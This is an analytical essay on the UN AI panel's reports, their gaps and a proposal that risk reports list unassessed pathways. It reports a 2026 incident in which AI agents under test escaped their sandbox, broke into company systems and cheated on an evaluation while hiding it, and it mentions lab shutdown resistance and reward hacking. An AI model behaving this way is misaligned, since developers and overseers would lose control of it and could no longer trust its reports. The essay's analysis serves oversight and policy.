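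The members serve in a personal capacity and are supposed to inform policy without prescribing it. According to the panel's press release *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), the UN neither reviews nor approves their findings. Governments choose the members but do not vote on the text, whereas they approve the IPCC's summaries line by line. Tony Oweke, a former AI negotiator for a bloc of 134 developing countries, describes the trade-off in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*: scientists need freedom from political influence to be credible, and governments need assessments that take account of political realities. The UN panel has much of that freedom, but a government that dislikes a finding can easily disown a text it never approved.

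The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* records its members' "broad, but not unilateral, agreement" with the findings, where "unilateral" presumably means "unanimous". Because no member has to endorse every point, forty people from very different fields can finish a report in four months, and a single sceptic cannot delete a warning. But the disclaimer does not show which points members doubted or how many members doubted them. Under the IPCC's principles, a report should include minority views in the document itself. The UN panel's mandate also includes documenting disagreements, so the panel could do the same for the most serious dangers.

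Readers should not count the UN panel and the International AI Safety Report as two independent sources. Bengio leads both, and the panel's *Preliminary Report* cites the Safety Report for some of its claims, including one that assurance of safety depends largely on developers' goodwill.

### Seven gaps in the Preliminary Report

The panel warns in its summary that it did not try to cover every opportunity and risk, only some of the most pressing. Like the International AI Safety Report, it describes an evidence dilemma. Near the end it lists seven "example areas" in which it cannot yet draw confident conclusions:

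| Area | What the panel cannot yet conclude | What it says is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Economic growth | Whether productivity gains on single tasks add up to gains for a whole economy | Evidence on new goods, services and markets |
| Jobs | What shape the effects on employment will take | Nothing specific |
| Chemical and biological misuse by non-state actors | How large the risk is, and under what conditions it could lead to a deliberate pandemic | Nothing specific |
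| Environment | AI's use of energy, water and minerals over its full life cycle | Standard measurement and reporting |
| Supply chain | Its full impacts, from mining to disposal | Further investigation |
| Governance instruments | Whether they work in practice | Evidence of real-world effects |
| Individuals and society | How individual use of AI adds up to effects on society, such as weaker social cohesion | Evidence on how effects build up over time |

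Most entries concern gradual changes. Only the entry on chemical and biological misuse concerns a sudden disaster, and it is one of the least informative. The panel writes that "AI is progressively lowering the expertise threshold for developing and deploying bioengineered agents", but adds that the extent of the risk and the conditions for a deliberate pandemic "remain poorly understood".

This tells readers the direction of the effect but not its size, which is better than saying nothing. However, the panel introduces the first half with "studies show", which is stronger than the mixed evidence in the International AI Safety Report supports. The panel also does not explain why the extent of the risk is poorly understood or what would help. EFSA's experts would have had to do both. The entry's title mentions chemical technologies, but its text covers only biology, so readers learn only that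 the gap includes chemical weapons.

### Why loss of control is not on the list

Control is a prominent subject elsewhere in the *Preliminary Report*. The panel states in its summary that "reliable methods for retaining control over highly autonomous AI systems are lacking", and it also writes that the gap between AI's abilities and the methods for managing its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes".

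The panel might have left the risk off the list because it considers the risk well understood or too small to include. More probably, the panel saw the lack of control methods as established and so put it with the findings. The word "example" also means the list may be incomplete, so nothing strictly follows from a subject's absence.

But the finding does not establish how large the danger is. A car without reliable brakes is defective, but the chance of a crash depends on how fast it is going and where. The risk from AI likewise depends on how capable agents become, how often they act against instructions and how much access people give them. An official who used the list to find out which questions science cannot answer would have missed the size of this risk, which is one of the most important.

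The panel wrote in its summary that there are no scientific guarantees that agents will not violate instructions. News reports used the same word more broadly. Rudaw, a Kurdish news outlet, opened its story by warning that there is no scientific guarantee that AI will remain under human control, and Xinhua quoted Bengio as saying that science cannot guarantee that AI will not cause catastrophic harm. Each claim is larger than the one before, since an agent that deletes a file against instructions has not escaped anyone's control. None of them gives much information about likelihood. Science cannot guarantee that a bridge will stand, whether the chance of collapse is one in a million or one in two.

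Rudaw also reported in its first paragraph that some AI systems had resisted attempts to shut them down. The panel had specified that this happened in laboratory settings.

### Military uses, a gap set by the mandate

The panel is much clearer about what it was not allowed to study. In a section on the scope of its mandate, it explains that the *Preliminary Report* does not cover military uses of AI or lethal autonomous weapons because resolution 79/325 limits the panel to "the non-military domain". It adds that malicious uses of chemical and biological technologies also fall outside the mandate to the extent that they concern the military. This explains why the entry in the table covers only non-state actors.

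Readers therefore know what is missing and who decided to leave it out, but not how much the omission matters. A state weapons programme has laboratories, money and trained staff that a terrorist group lacks, so AI might help it in other ways and perhaps more. The entry on non-state actors covers only part of the danger. More research cannot close this gap, because the mandate excludes state programmes. The General Assembly would have to change the mandate or give the subject to another body, as it did when it created the panel on nuclear war.

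The exclusion also covers some cases of loss of control. If an army could no longer stop an AI system it had put in charge of its drones, most people would call that a loss of control, but the panel could not assess it. The section on scope does not mention this overlap.

### The incident and the September brief

Between May and July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was training and testing on cybersecurity tasks got past the restrictions on their test environment and broke into parts of OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems. They cheated on an evaluation and tried to hide it, and no person directed the individual steps.

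On 21 September the panel published an advance unedited version of its brief on the incident, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*. The brief relied on disclosures by both companies, an investigation by METR (an organisation that tests what AI models can do) and wider research. Like the Ozone Trends Panel of 1988, the panel took up a single question while governments were still deciding what to do. In July it had named subjects for briefs, including child safety and the environment but not loss of control, so the incident probably changed its plans.

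The panel defines loss of control as a situation in which people cannot count on being able to steer, restrict or shut off an autonomous AI system. Before the panel existed, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed a working group that would define risk broadly enough to include loss of control and suggest thresholds for measuring it.

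The UN panel's definition of loss of control is much wider than the one in the International AI Safety Report, which requires that regaining control be extremely costly or impossible. OpenAI arguably lost control of its agents for a while under the panel's definition, because its restrictions did not reliably constrain them, but not under the stricter one, because people stopped the agents. The panel calls the worse outcome "severe" loss of control. A wide definition helps people who collect reports of small failures before they become large ones, but many readers will take "loss of control" to mean a catastrophe even without the word "severe".

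### Evidence about this summer and guesses about the future

The panel's brief separates what the incident shows from what might happen later. At the launch, Bengio similarly distinguished what scientists know from what they can only "plausibly" extrapolate, which experts still disagree about, according to The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against 'apocalyptic' rhetoric on risks*.

Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'* quotes a passage that distinguishes misalignment from ordinary error. An AI system may give a wrong answer because it lacks knowledge or makes a random mistake, and developers can often reduce such failures by making it more competent. A misaligned system is capable, but its actions consistently work towards a goal that conflicts with what the user wants. Better planning can make this failure worse by helping the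 system reach that goal.

This is a good reason not to expect the problem to disappear as models improve, but it assumes that developers will make agents better at planning without also correcting their goals. They might do both, and the panel can only extrapolate to estimate how often they will.

The panel gives no probability or date for a severe loss of control. It also refuses to treat this uncertainty as evidence that AI systems will stay controllable, and it points out that stopping these agents does not show that people could stop more capable ones. A rough calculation supports this last point. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that people will be able to control much more capable agents. Suppose also that the chance of people stopping this summer's weaker agents was 95% if they will have that ability and 90% if they won't. Learning that people did stop the weaker agents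 should then raise the reader's estimate to only about 51%.

The same reasoning applies to the break-in. If OpenAI's security was so poor that a break-in was likely whether or not people will be able to control future agents, then the break-in is weak evidence about whether they will. These figures are invented, but they show why the panel was right not to base a forecast on one incident.

### The precautionary principle

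The panel does not treat uncertainty as reassurance, a position that resembles part of the precautionary principle. In the Rio Declaration of 1992, governments agreed that where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage to the environment, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. The principle holds that not knowing whether something is dangerous is different from knowing it is safe, and that governments should not wait for certainty before acting. A panel that may not prescribe policy can make the first point but has to leave decisions about action to governments. The panel therefore made no recommendations in the brief and described methods from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity as options.

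Stronger versions of the principle require whoever introduces a technology to show that it is safe. The EU's law on food additives comes close. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has objected that such versions can forbid every choice, since doing nothing also has risks. Delaying an AI system that finds tumours earlier could lead to deaths, as could releasing an uncontrollable system.

The Rio wording largely avoids this objection because it asks for cost-effective measures. Isolating test systems properly is an easy case, since it would help whether the incident was an early sign of something worse or only a lapse in security. A long halt to training new models is a much harder case because its value depends on a probability the panel declined to give.

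### Was it mainly poor security?

*The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure*, by Recorded Future, a company that sells security services, describes most of the techniques as familiar from attacks by people. One expert told Scientific American he thought better planning could have limited the breach, though he said he did not know the details of OpenAI's set-up. He still expected people to look back on the incident as a turning point in AI safety.

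The companies disclosed modest damage. According to Recorded Future, Hugging Face found no evidence that anyone had altered its public models or software, and the only customer content the agents reached was five datasets, apparently related to cybersecurity tests.

The panel does not dispute the security failures. Its press release calls it the "default interpretation" that basic cybersecurity practices were overlooked, before it turns to the "more insidious and grave concern" about how companies train agents. The incident supports some conclusions much better than others:

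| Claim | Support from the incident |
|---|---|
| Agents can carry out a complex break-in without a person directing each step | Strong, since two companies and an outside investigator examined it |
| OpenAI's safeguards were inadequate | Strong, since isolation, credential handling, monitoring and response all failed |
| Training can produce agents that break rules and hide it | Strong for these agents, but nobody knows how common it is |
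| Agents in ordinary use will do the same | Weak, since the task was hacking and OpenAI had reduced the models' tendency to refuse |
| More capable agents will permanently escape human control | Very little, for or against |

Poor security explains why the agents got past the barrier, but not why they tried to or why they concealed the cheating. A better barrier would have kept them inside, but their attempts to get past it would still have shown that their behaviour conflicted with what the developers wanted. The security failure and the misalignment are therefore separate findings, and fixing the first could hide the second if a company records only the attempts that succeed.

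Heidy Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objects less to the word "misalignment" than to the dramatic language around it. She argued that terms such as "rogue" and "loss of human control" confuse autonomy with a faulty reward function, since people had directed the AI to do the task and given it the access to do so (Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack*). A reward function is the score that training pushes a model to increase. If it rewards solving a test regardless of the method, training can favour cheating.

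This is closer to the panel's account than it sounds. The panel names reward hacking, in which a system gets a high score without doing what its developers wanted, as one way that training leads to misaligned behaviour. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident*, which takes the danger very seriously, describes an AI that was given a problem to solve and was "a little too success-oriented". Both sides can therefore agree on the cause, but they disagree about whether developers can fix the scoring one task at a time, or whether training agents to succeed will keep producing such behaviour in forms that nobody anticipated.

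More cases would help to decide this, but only if we also know roughly how many runs went well. On 16 September OpenAI published six reports of other misbehaviour, including models that hid mistakes from users and one that left instructions to conceal cheating. It cautioned that the reports do not show how often misalignment occurs and are not a full account, according to CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain*. Six cases in a thousand runs would be far more alarming than six in a billion. OpenAI also chose which cases to publish, and it had earlier kept quiet about its agents taking over a dormant German wiki.

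A more informative test would put the same agents in a well-isolated environment, with and without the reduced refusals, and count how often they try to escape. The count would be too low if agents behaved better because they recognised the test, but it would still give the panel a rate, which it cannot get from a collection of incidents. Outsiders also need fuller records. In *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, Mowshowitz (2026) complained that OpenAI's technical report included essentially none of the models' written reasoning, while METR's did. He thinks OpenAI wrongly treats the problem as mostly prosaic.

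The panel concluded that developers need to combine several layers of safeguards. But several layers failed at once, and an agent that understands its safeguards could look for a combination of weaknesses, as a saboteur would at a nuclear plant. Qinghua Lu, a member of the panel, acknowledged that practices from aviation, medicine and cybersecurity may not be enough as agents become more capable, more autonomous and harder to monitor.

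### Reactions to the brief

The panel was less cautious in its publicity than in its claims about the future. The press release includes the statement that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling", a general verdict, although the incident showed only that one company's safeguards had failed. Reporters naturally quoted it. Hindustan Times' *UN panel raises questions about the way AI models are currently trained* used it to describe safeguards in general as ineffective, though it also gave the panel's definition of loss of control and explained that the term did not mean a science-fiction disaster.

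On the same day, several members warned against apocalyptic language. A former Anthropic employee had recently claimed that AI developers believed the technology could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Joelle Barral, a panel member and Google DeepMind executive, responded that "investing in fear is not that helpful". The panel's findings affect Barral's employer, but Ressa, who doesn't work for such a company, similarly complained that the debate treats AI risk as either the end of the world or unimportant (The Straits Times).

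Tech Policy Press' *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* makes a different criticism. It argues that a focus on what AI systems can do draws attention away from who builds them to do it, and that warnings of existential risk work as free advertising for the industry. The advertising charge is hard to reconcile with a brief that reports a string of failures at OpenAI. The argument about responsibility is stronger, because the panel wrote that basic security practices "were overlooked" without saying in that sentence who overlooked them. People at OpenAI reduced the models' refusals, designed the scoring and decided how to isolate the agents, even though nobody directed the agents' individual steps.

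On the day the brief came out, 22 countries, led by Finland's president and Norway's prime minister, adopted a declaration that AI "must remain under human direction, insight and control". dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance* reports that the declaration also pointed to the need for an independent supervisory body. Diplomats had negotiated the declaration beforehand, so the brief can hardly have caused it, but the brief gave them a definition of the control they wanted to keep.

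By the end of September the panel had not published a second brief. It plans to post revised versions of the first, and its next annual report is due in time for a UN meeting on AI governance in New York in May 2027. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*, a paper from the Institute for Security and Technology, an American research group, offers one way to describe progress towards a severe loss of control without giving a probability. It classes the Hugging Face incident as an "indication", meaning documented evidence that a worrying pattern occurs in practice, and uses a warning scale from level 0 (normal operation) to level 5 (a fundamental compromise of control). With a scale like this, the panel could state what has already happened and what observation would make it more worried. The panel would still need a record of the tests in which agents had the chance to break out and did not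 try.

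## The case for listing unassessed pathways in AI risk reports

The UN panel's list of seven gaps left out loss of control and often did not explain what evidence was missing. A stricter version would require every AI risk report to list unassessed pathways, including companies' reports on their own models and assessments that governments commission. For each pathway, the report would explain why it could not be assessed and what would make an assessment possible. The rule would not oblige anyone to act on an entry.

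### Who has argued for parts of the proposal

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, supplies much of the argument for listing unassessed pathways, although its subject is numerical risk models. AI risk modelers have to pick a few scenarios out of a very large number, so their estimates of total risk tend to be too low, and many current methods may in effect give only a lower bound. A lower bound can be good enough for choosing between two safeguards, but deciding that a system is safe to release calls for something closer to a worst case. The paper also points out that there is no objective test of when a set of scenarios is large enough, even for cyberattacks, where analysts share catalogues of attackers' methods.

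As with the reactor study, pessimistic figures for the scenarios that analysts include may offset the omission of others. But readers can only begin to judge whether they do if the report lists the omitted scenarios.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) recommends a related measure, fast and broad screening for unknown risks before a company releases a model. The document, to which more than 100 people from 13 countries contributed, is also meant to highlight where research needs more transparency and reporting. But it is an agenda for a whole field, so a minister could read it without learning which pathways a particular risk report had skipped.

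### What the EU code of practice requires

The EU published a code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. The code is voluntary, and companies may show in other ways that they comply with the AI Act, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Act is binding, and the European Commission's powers to request information or recall a model were due to start on 2 August 2026. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, judged that the code's safety chapter went far beyond what the industry was doing.

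The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the text of that chapter. The experts who led the drafting assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would fall under it. Before one of these companies puts a model on the market, it works roughly as follows:

1. It compiles a list of risks the model could pose, starting from broad types. According to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), these include risks to public health, safety and fundamental rights.
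2. It decides which of them are "systemic", and adds some that the code specifies for everyone. Loss of control is one of these, according to GovAI's *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*.
3. It writes scenarios for each systemic risk, tests the model, and estimates how probable and how severe the harm would be.
4. It sends the EU's AI Office a Model Report with the results and its reasons for thinking the risks acceptable.

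A company can leave out a pathway at step 2 or step 3 without saying so in its report. It has to describe how it identified risks, but none of the measures on Model Reports requires it to list the candidates it discarded or could not judge. The number of scenarios at step 3 only has to be "appropriate". The code also requires an estimate for every systemic risk and accepts a single word such as "moderate". A company with no evidence either way therefore has to write something that looks like a judgement, which EFSA's rule against words like "minor" is meant to prevent.

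Several provisions come close to requiring a list of unassessed pathways. Companies must state the foreseeable conditions under which their case for a model would no longer hold. They must also explain their assumptions about how people will use the model, and leave a safety margin in case tests fail to draw out its full abilities. In the preamble, they recognise that precaution is particularly important where the data do not yet permit a complete assessment. When they report a serious incident, they must record which required facts they do not yet have. This last rule is nearly what the proposal needs, but it applies only after a serious incident has occurred.

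American state laws also require disclosure. According to Jackson and colleagues, California's SB 53 requires developers to assess catastrophic risks, meaning those that could plausibly contribute to more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, and to publish the results. New York's RAISE Act requires them to disclose their safety frameworks. California's law, like the EU's, largely leaves the method of assessment undefined, so companies have considerable freedom to choose which pathways they examine. Some developers have voluntarily disclosed individual gaps. Anthropic, for example, reported that it could not rule out that further tests would find Claude Opus 4 dangerous.

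### When the safety argument may be wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give a formal reason to distrust very low risk figures. If a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion, that is the chance *provided the report's argument is sound*. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the argument is sound. The probability a reader needs is then

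P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A)

where P(X|A) means the probability of X if A is true. The report supplies only P(X|A). Ord and colleagues work through an example with these values:

- The risk if the argument is sound, P(X|A), is 10⁻⁹, or one in a billion.
- The chance that the argument is flawed, P(not A), is 10⁻³, or one in a thousand.
- The risk if it is flawed, P(X|not A), is also 10⁻³.

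The first product is just under 10⁻⁹, and the second is 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁶. The total is about one in a million, a thousand times the reported figure, and 99.9% of it comes from the possibility of a flaw. If a refined calculation gave one in a trillion, the total would hardly change.

One in a thousand may be too low an estimate of the chance of a serious flaw. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if all of them got as much scrutiny as papers in the top journals do. They also cite a check of papers in Nature and the British Medical Journal in which about 11% of the statistical results were wrong, though most of the errors were slips in rounding and copying, which need not overturn a conclusion.

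"Probing the Improbable" distinguishes flaws in the background theory, in the model and in the calculations. Castle Bravo, an American nuclear test in 1954, had a flawed model. Its designers expected an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out a reaction of lithium-7 that supplied most of the energy. The fallout reached a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the crew died. As with the ozone hole, the theory was adequate but the model lacked a reaction. A list of what the model ignored could have included the lithium-7 reaction.

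A flaw could just as well mean that the true risk is lower, but a risk of one in a billion has almost no room to fall, so nearly any correction raises it. Ord and colleagues admit that their reasoning also applies to their own paper. Even if there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and the reader should take the reported figure at face value, the total risk is still about 10⁻⁷, a hundred times the reported figure.

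Few AI reports claim a risk as low as one in a billion, but the formula matters for them because their arguments are much more likely to be flawed. Suppose a developer argues that a model has a 0.1% chance of causing a disaster, but there is a 10% chance that the developer's tests missed a dangerous ability, in which case the risk is 5%. The total risk is about 0.6%, six times the developer's figure. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones.

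A list of unassessed pathways gives readers some idea of what "not A" contains, meaning the ways the report's argument could be wrong, though it doesn't make the argument sounder. Someone who knows only that a report may be wrong has no way to estimate P(X|not A), the probability of the outcome if the argument fails. If the report states that nobody tested whether several copies of a model would cooperate against their instructions, a specialist can at least form an opinion about how bad that would be. The list can't include flaws that nobody has thought of, but they are still part of "not A".

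### How cosmic rays limit the risk from colliders

Ord and colleagues tested their reasoning on particle colliders, machines that crash atomic nuclei or smaller particles together at nearly the speed of light. According to *The Black Hole Case* (2009), people raised the concern in 1999 that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), about to start up on Long Island, might create black holes. *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, by Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, named and examined three pathways. A black hole might swallow the Earth. The collisions might tip empty space into a lower-energy state, which would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything. Or they might produce a strangelet, a lump of hypothetical matter that could turn ordinary nuclei into more of itself.

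Theory alone could not firmly exclude the second pathway, but nature had already run the experiment. Cosmic rays are fast particles from space that have been hitting each other, and every planet and star, for billions of years. The argument goes like this:

1. About 10⁴⁷ comparable collisions have happened in the part of the universe whose effects could have reached the Earth.
2. None of them destroyed space, since it is still here.
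3. If the chance per collision were much higher than 1 in 10⁴⁷, at least one of them would probably have done so.
4. RHIC was going to make about 2 × 10¹¹ collisions, so the chance of a disaster over its lifetime is at most about 2 × 10⁻³⁶.

The method did not require a model of how space would collapse. *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008) applied it to the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) near Geneva. More than 3 × 10²² cosmic rays with at least the LHC's energy have struck the Earth, equivalent to running the collider's entire programme about 100,000 times.

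The comparison with nature is inexact because whatever a cosmic ray produces when it hits the Moon keeps moving fast and may fly straight through. In a collider, two beams meet head-on, so a new particle could be nearly at rest and have time to do damage. For black holes, Ellis and colleagues therefore turned to white dwarfs and neutron stars, which have survived even though they are dense enough to stop fast black holes. Jaffe and colleagues conceded that a sufficiently unlikely set of assumptions about strangelets would make the cosmic-ray bounds irrelevant, but added that these assumptions would not make a dangerous strangelet more likely. They relied mainly on the physics, under which a strangelet could do harm only if four separate conditions held, each of which experts considered unlikely.

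One of the safety arguments turned out to be flawed. An analysis that formed a key part of the case for RHIC had put the strangelet risk below 2 × 10⁻⁹ a year, using a chain of about 30 steps. Ord and colleagues calculate that a 1-in-10,000 chance of error at each step would give a 0.3% chance of an error somewhere in the chain, which is far larger than the risk being estimated. In 2005, five years after RHIC started running, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed that the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because people could only find themselves on a planet that had survived. After correcting for this, they put the risk from colliders below 10⁻¹² a year, lower than the original figure. The argument's conclusion was still right, which suggests that the risk can be very small even when the argument for safety is flawed.

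The best protection against a flaw in one safety argument is a second argument that does not depend on the first. The case that black holes made at the LHC would be harmless has three arguments, and all three would have to fail for a black hole to be dangerous. Physicists expected any black hole to evaporate at once. If it did not, it would probably keep an electric charge, and cosmic rays would long ago have left similar black holes stuck inside the Earth, which has survived. If it lost its charge as well, white dwarfs would not have lasted as long as they have if such black holes were dangerous.

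Physicists have not published odds for a black-hole disaster at the LHC, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), but one of them, Michelangelo Mangano, gave a figure of less than 10⁻⁴⁰ at a conference. Even with three layers of argument, the chance that physicists have misunderstood something relevant must be many times larger than that. Ord and colleagues thought the 2008 safety report should not be the final word. In their illustration, society accepts at most 1,000 expected deaths, and the report has a 1-in-10,000 chance of being flawed. The chance of disaster if the report is flawed would then have to be below 0.15%, and they wanted an argument that it was. Whether their demand was reasonable depends almost entirely on the chance of disaster given a flaw, which nobody can measure.

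### Whether AI has a natural test

For AI systems, the nearest equivalent to billions of years of cosmic-ray evidence is a record of ordinary use. If agents complete a million tasks without once trying to get past their restrictions, the true rate of such attempts is probably below about three in a million. This follows from the statistical rule that zero events in N trials puts the rate below 3/N, with 95% confidence. Like the cosmic-ray bound, this one needs no theory of what happens inside the system.

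The record of past AI use covers only the models and tasks in it. Cosmic rays can inform collider safety assessments because many have more energy than any collider produces, but the next AI model will usually be more capable than those already in use. People who want to misuse AI also learn from experience, and a model may behave differently when it has more access or fewer people are watching.

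The bound is also too loose to be useful for rare disasters. One year without an AI-assisted pandemic shows only that such pandemics probably happen fewer than three times a year. Lowering the bound to one a century would take 300 years without such a pandemic, with no change in the models or the attackers.

Models that anyone can download might provide a partial test, because users can strip out their safeguards. Casper and Mindermann put them 3 to 12 months behind the best closed models. If such a model has been available for a year and nobody has caused mass harm with it, that is some evidence about how dangerous models of that ability are, though attackers may simply be slow.

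Jackson and colleagues warn that even the comparison with attacks made without AI is getting harder. As people use AI for more of their ordinary work, researchers will struggle to find attacks that certainly didn't involve it, and will lose the baseline they need to measure what AI adds. Researchers usually check risk models against real events, as insurers do with floods, but the catastrophes that AI risk models describe have not happened and near misses are poorly documented. AI assessors will have to keep many entries open, whereas physicists could close most of theirs with bounds from astronomical observations.

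### A sample entry

The entry below is an illustration and does not come from any report. Casper and Mindermann describe the practice it starts from, in which developers increasingly use AI to oversee other AI systems, even in safety evaluations, and the people in charge may struggle to check the AI overseers.

| Field | Illustrative entry |
|---|---|
| Pathway | A developer uses one AI model to monitor another. Because the two had similar training, both miss the same kind of fault. An agent switches off part of its monitoring, no one notices, and it later damages systems that hospitals or power grids depend on. |
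| Reason unassessed | No published data on how often related models miss the same faults, and no agreed model of what would follow. |
| What is known | Developers use AI overseers, and agents have got past one developer's restrictions. *For doubt:* people and ordinary security software also watch these systems and might catch the fault. Leaving the pathway out can only make the report's total too low. |
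| What would allow an assessment | Developers plant known faults and count how many the AI overseer misses, how many human reviewers miss, and how many both miss. |
| Date of review | March 2027, or within a month of a relevant incident. |
| Who holds the missing data | The developers, in their internal monitoring logs. |

Readers would learn a lot from the test in the fourth row, and it would cost little. If the AI overseer and the human reviewers each miss one planted fault in ten, and their mistakes are unrelated, one in a hundred will get past both. If they miss the same faults, one in ten will get past both, and the second check adds nothing.

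The last row tells a government whom to ask for the logs.

### Endless lists and official speculation

A critic could reasonably ask where such a list would end. Jackson and colleagues mention a Massachusetts Institute of Technology repository that catalogues a large number of AI risks, many of them overlapping. A determined pessimist can connect almost any event to a disaster. Jaffe and colleagues faced the same problem with strangelets, and wrote that no limit is possible for someone who allows "arbitrarily poor physics assumptions".

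A report can keep its list of unassessed pathways short by requiring each entry to describe a mechanism by which the AI system makes the harm more likely than it would otherwise be. "AI may have effects that nobody can foresee" is true but fails this test. Ord and colleagues use similar reasoning about dropping a pencil. Nobody can prove that this will not destroy the world, but there is no plausible mechanism, and *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy it, so the two possibilities cancel out. *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument*, a forum post, makes a similar point about a lottery. The draw may be rigged, but there is no more reason to think it is rigged for one player than for another, so doubts about the draw do not change any player's chances.

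Listing a pathway is a request to test it and does not block any technology. This answers a related worry that, if tiny probabilities count, anyone who imagines a big enough disaster can block any technology. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) replies instead that the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are very far from tiny. That may be so for AI as a whole, but this reply is weaker because a single pathway on the list could still be extremely improbable.

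Putting a danger on an official list also makes it seem more credible. A campaigner could write that a UN panel "lists" some remote danger and leave out the word "unassessed". But people will speculate about AI whether or not a panel does, and the RHIC review is a good model of how to respond. It had "speculative" in its title, set out what would have to be true for each disaster to happen, and gave reasons to doubt it. The sample entry likewise includes a reason for doubt, which would reduce the problem but not remove it.

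### Hazardous details

In biology, an entry could help an attacker by revealing a route that nobody tests for or guards. A report can mostly avoid this by describing the gap at two levels of detail. The public entry might read: "We did not assess whether the model would help a small group to obtain a dangerous pathogen, because a realistic test could break the law." This gives an attacker nothing to work with. A restricted version, available only to officials and vetted researchers, would specify which step the testers had not examined.

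The EU's code already works this way. The AI Office receives the full Model Report, except for anything that national security laws require a company to remove, and the public gets a summary where one is necessary. Jackson and colleagues also want tiered disclosure. A company could abuse this by putting its most embarrassing gaps in the restricted part and calling them hazardous. To limit this, the public version should state how many entries it leaves out and which outside body has read them. In a few cases, even the existence of a gap may be too dangerous to publish, and the public count will then be wrong.

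### Bargaining over entries

Governments will not want to see their own programmes on a list, and delegates who negotiate a text line by line could bargain over which entries to leave out. The simplest way to prevent this is to keep the list out of the negotiation. The authors would decide what goes on it, as the International AI Safety Report's writers do for their whole text, and a government that disagreed could attach a signed comment. The drawback is that governments could more easily disown the list, as with the UN panel's reports.

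In a company, the staff who test a model bargain with those who want to sell it, and outsiders don't see the bargaining. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) recommends that outside reviewers analyze risk pathways themselves and compare their analysis with the developer's. Any pathway that only the reviewers found would then need an explanation.

Two separate lists can also give a rough estimate of how many pathways both sides missed. Ecologists estimate fish populations the same way, by marking one catch and seeing how many marked fish turn up in the next. Suppose the company lists 12 pathways, the reviewers list 10, and 6 are on both lists. The reviewers found half of the company's pathways, and if they also found half of all pathways, the total is about 20. The two lists together contain 16, so about 4 are missing. This method assumes that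 the two groups searched independently. In practice they will have read many of the same papers, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low, so 4 is better treated as a minimum.

### Empty entries and false completeness

A company's lawyers would probably like an entry such as "future capabilities may create unforeseen risks", because the company could claim to have warned everyone if something went wrong. The UN panel's entry on chemical and biological misuse is nearly as vague, though the panel had no such motive.

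Editors can catch most of this by rejecting any entry that does not name the missing test or data. They could ask whether a researcher could use the entry to write a funding application, or an official could use it to write a letter requesting documents. The name of whoever holds the data is particularly hard to fake, because somebody can contact that organisation to check the entry. Some honest entries would fail this test because nobody yet knows what evidence would help. In those cases, the authors should state that the useful evidence is unknown.

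The hardest objection to answer is that readers may assume the list is complete. People who read about 14 unassessed pathways may conclude that there are only 14, much as the students shown the incomplete car diagram put too few failures under "other". The list could begin with a description of the search and an estimate of how many pathways it missed, but the earlier experiments give little reason to think that general warnings work well.

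A government therefore still needs protections, such as the safety margin in the EU's code or the layers of defence at a nuclear plant, against dangers that nobody has named. If officials weakened those protections because a list looked thorough, the list would have made things worse. The budget question in the experiment with the invented power plant could test whether a list has this effect.

### Rules for admitting and removing entries

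Ellis and colleagues considered every speculative scenario for new particles or states of matter that the scientific literature had discussed and that raised a safety issue. This is a clear rule and a cheap one to follow. It would have put smoke on a list in 1975, because Robert Ayres had already written about the fires that a nuclear war would start. For AI it is too narrow, since much of the relevant knowledge is inside companies that do not publish it. A workable set of conditions might be:

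1. Somebody has described the pathway as a chain of causes, either in a publication or in a signed submission, which the authors may keep confidential.
2. The harm would exceed a stated size. California's threshold of 50 deaths or $1 billion would do.
3. The AI system makes the harm more likely than it would otherwise be.
4. The report gives no judgement of how likely or how large the harm is.

A minority of the authors, perhaps a quarter, should be enough to add a pathway to the list. A list that needed everyone's agreement would tend to have the same gaps as the consensus report it accompanies. Some weak entries would get in, but each would take up only a few lines and contain no claim about likelihood.

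Removing an entry should be harder. The authors could remove one after assessing the pathway and putting their judgement in the main text, or after at least two independent arguments had shown that the risk was below a stated level, as physicists did for black holes. A lack of reported cases would not be enough, for the same reason it was not enough for the WHO in March 2020. A single study that weakened the case would not be enough either. After the 2024 study of ice cliffs at Thwaites Glacier, for example, the right response would have been to rewrite "what is known" and keep the entry. The authors should record every removal and the reason for it. Companies that follow the EU's code already have to include a change log whenever they update a Model Report.

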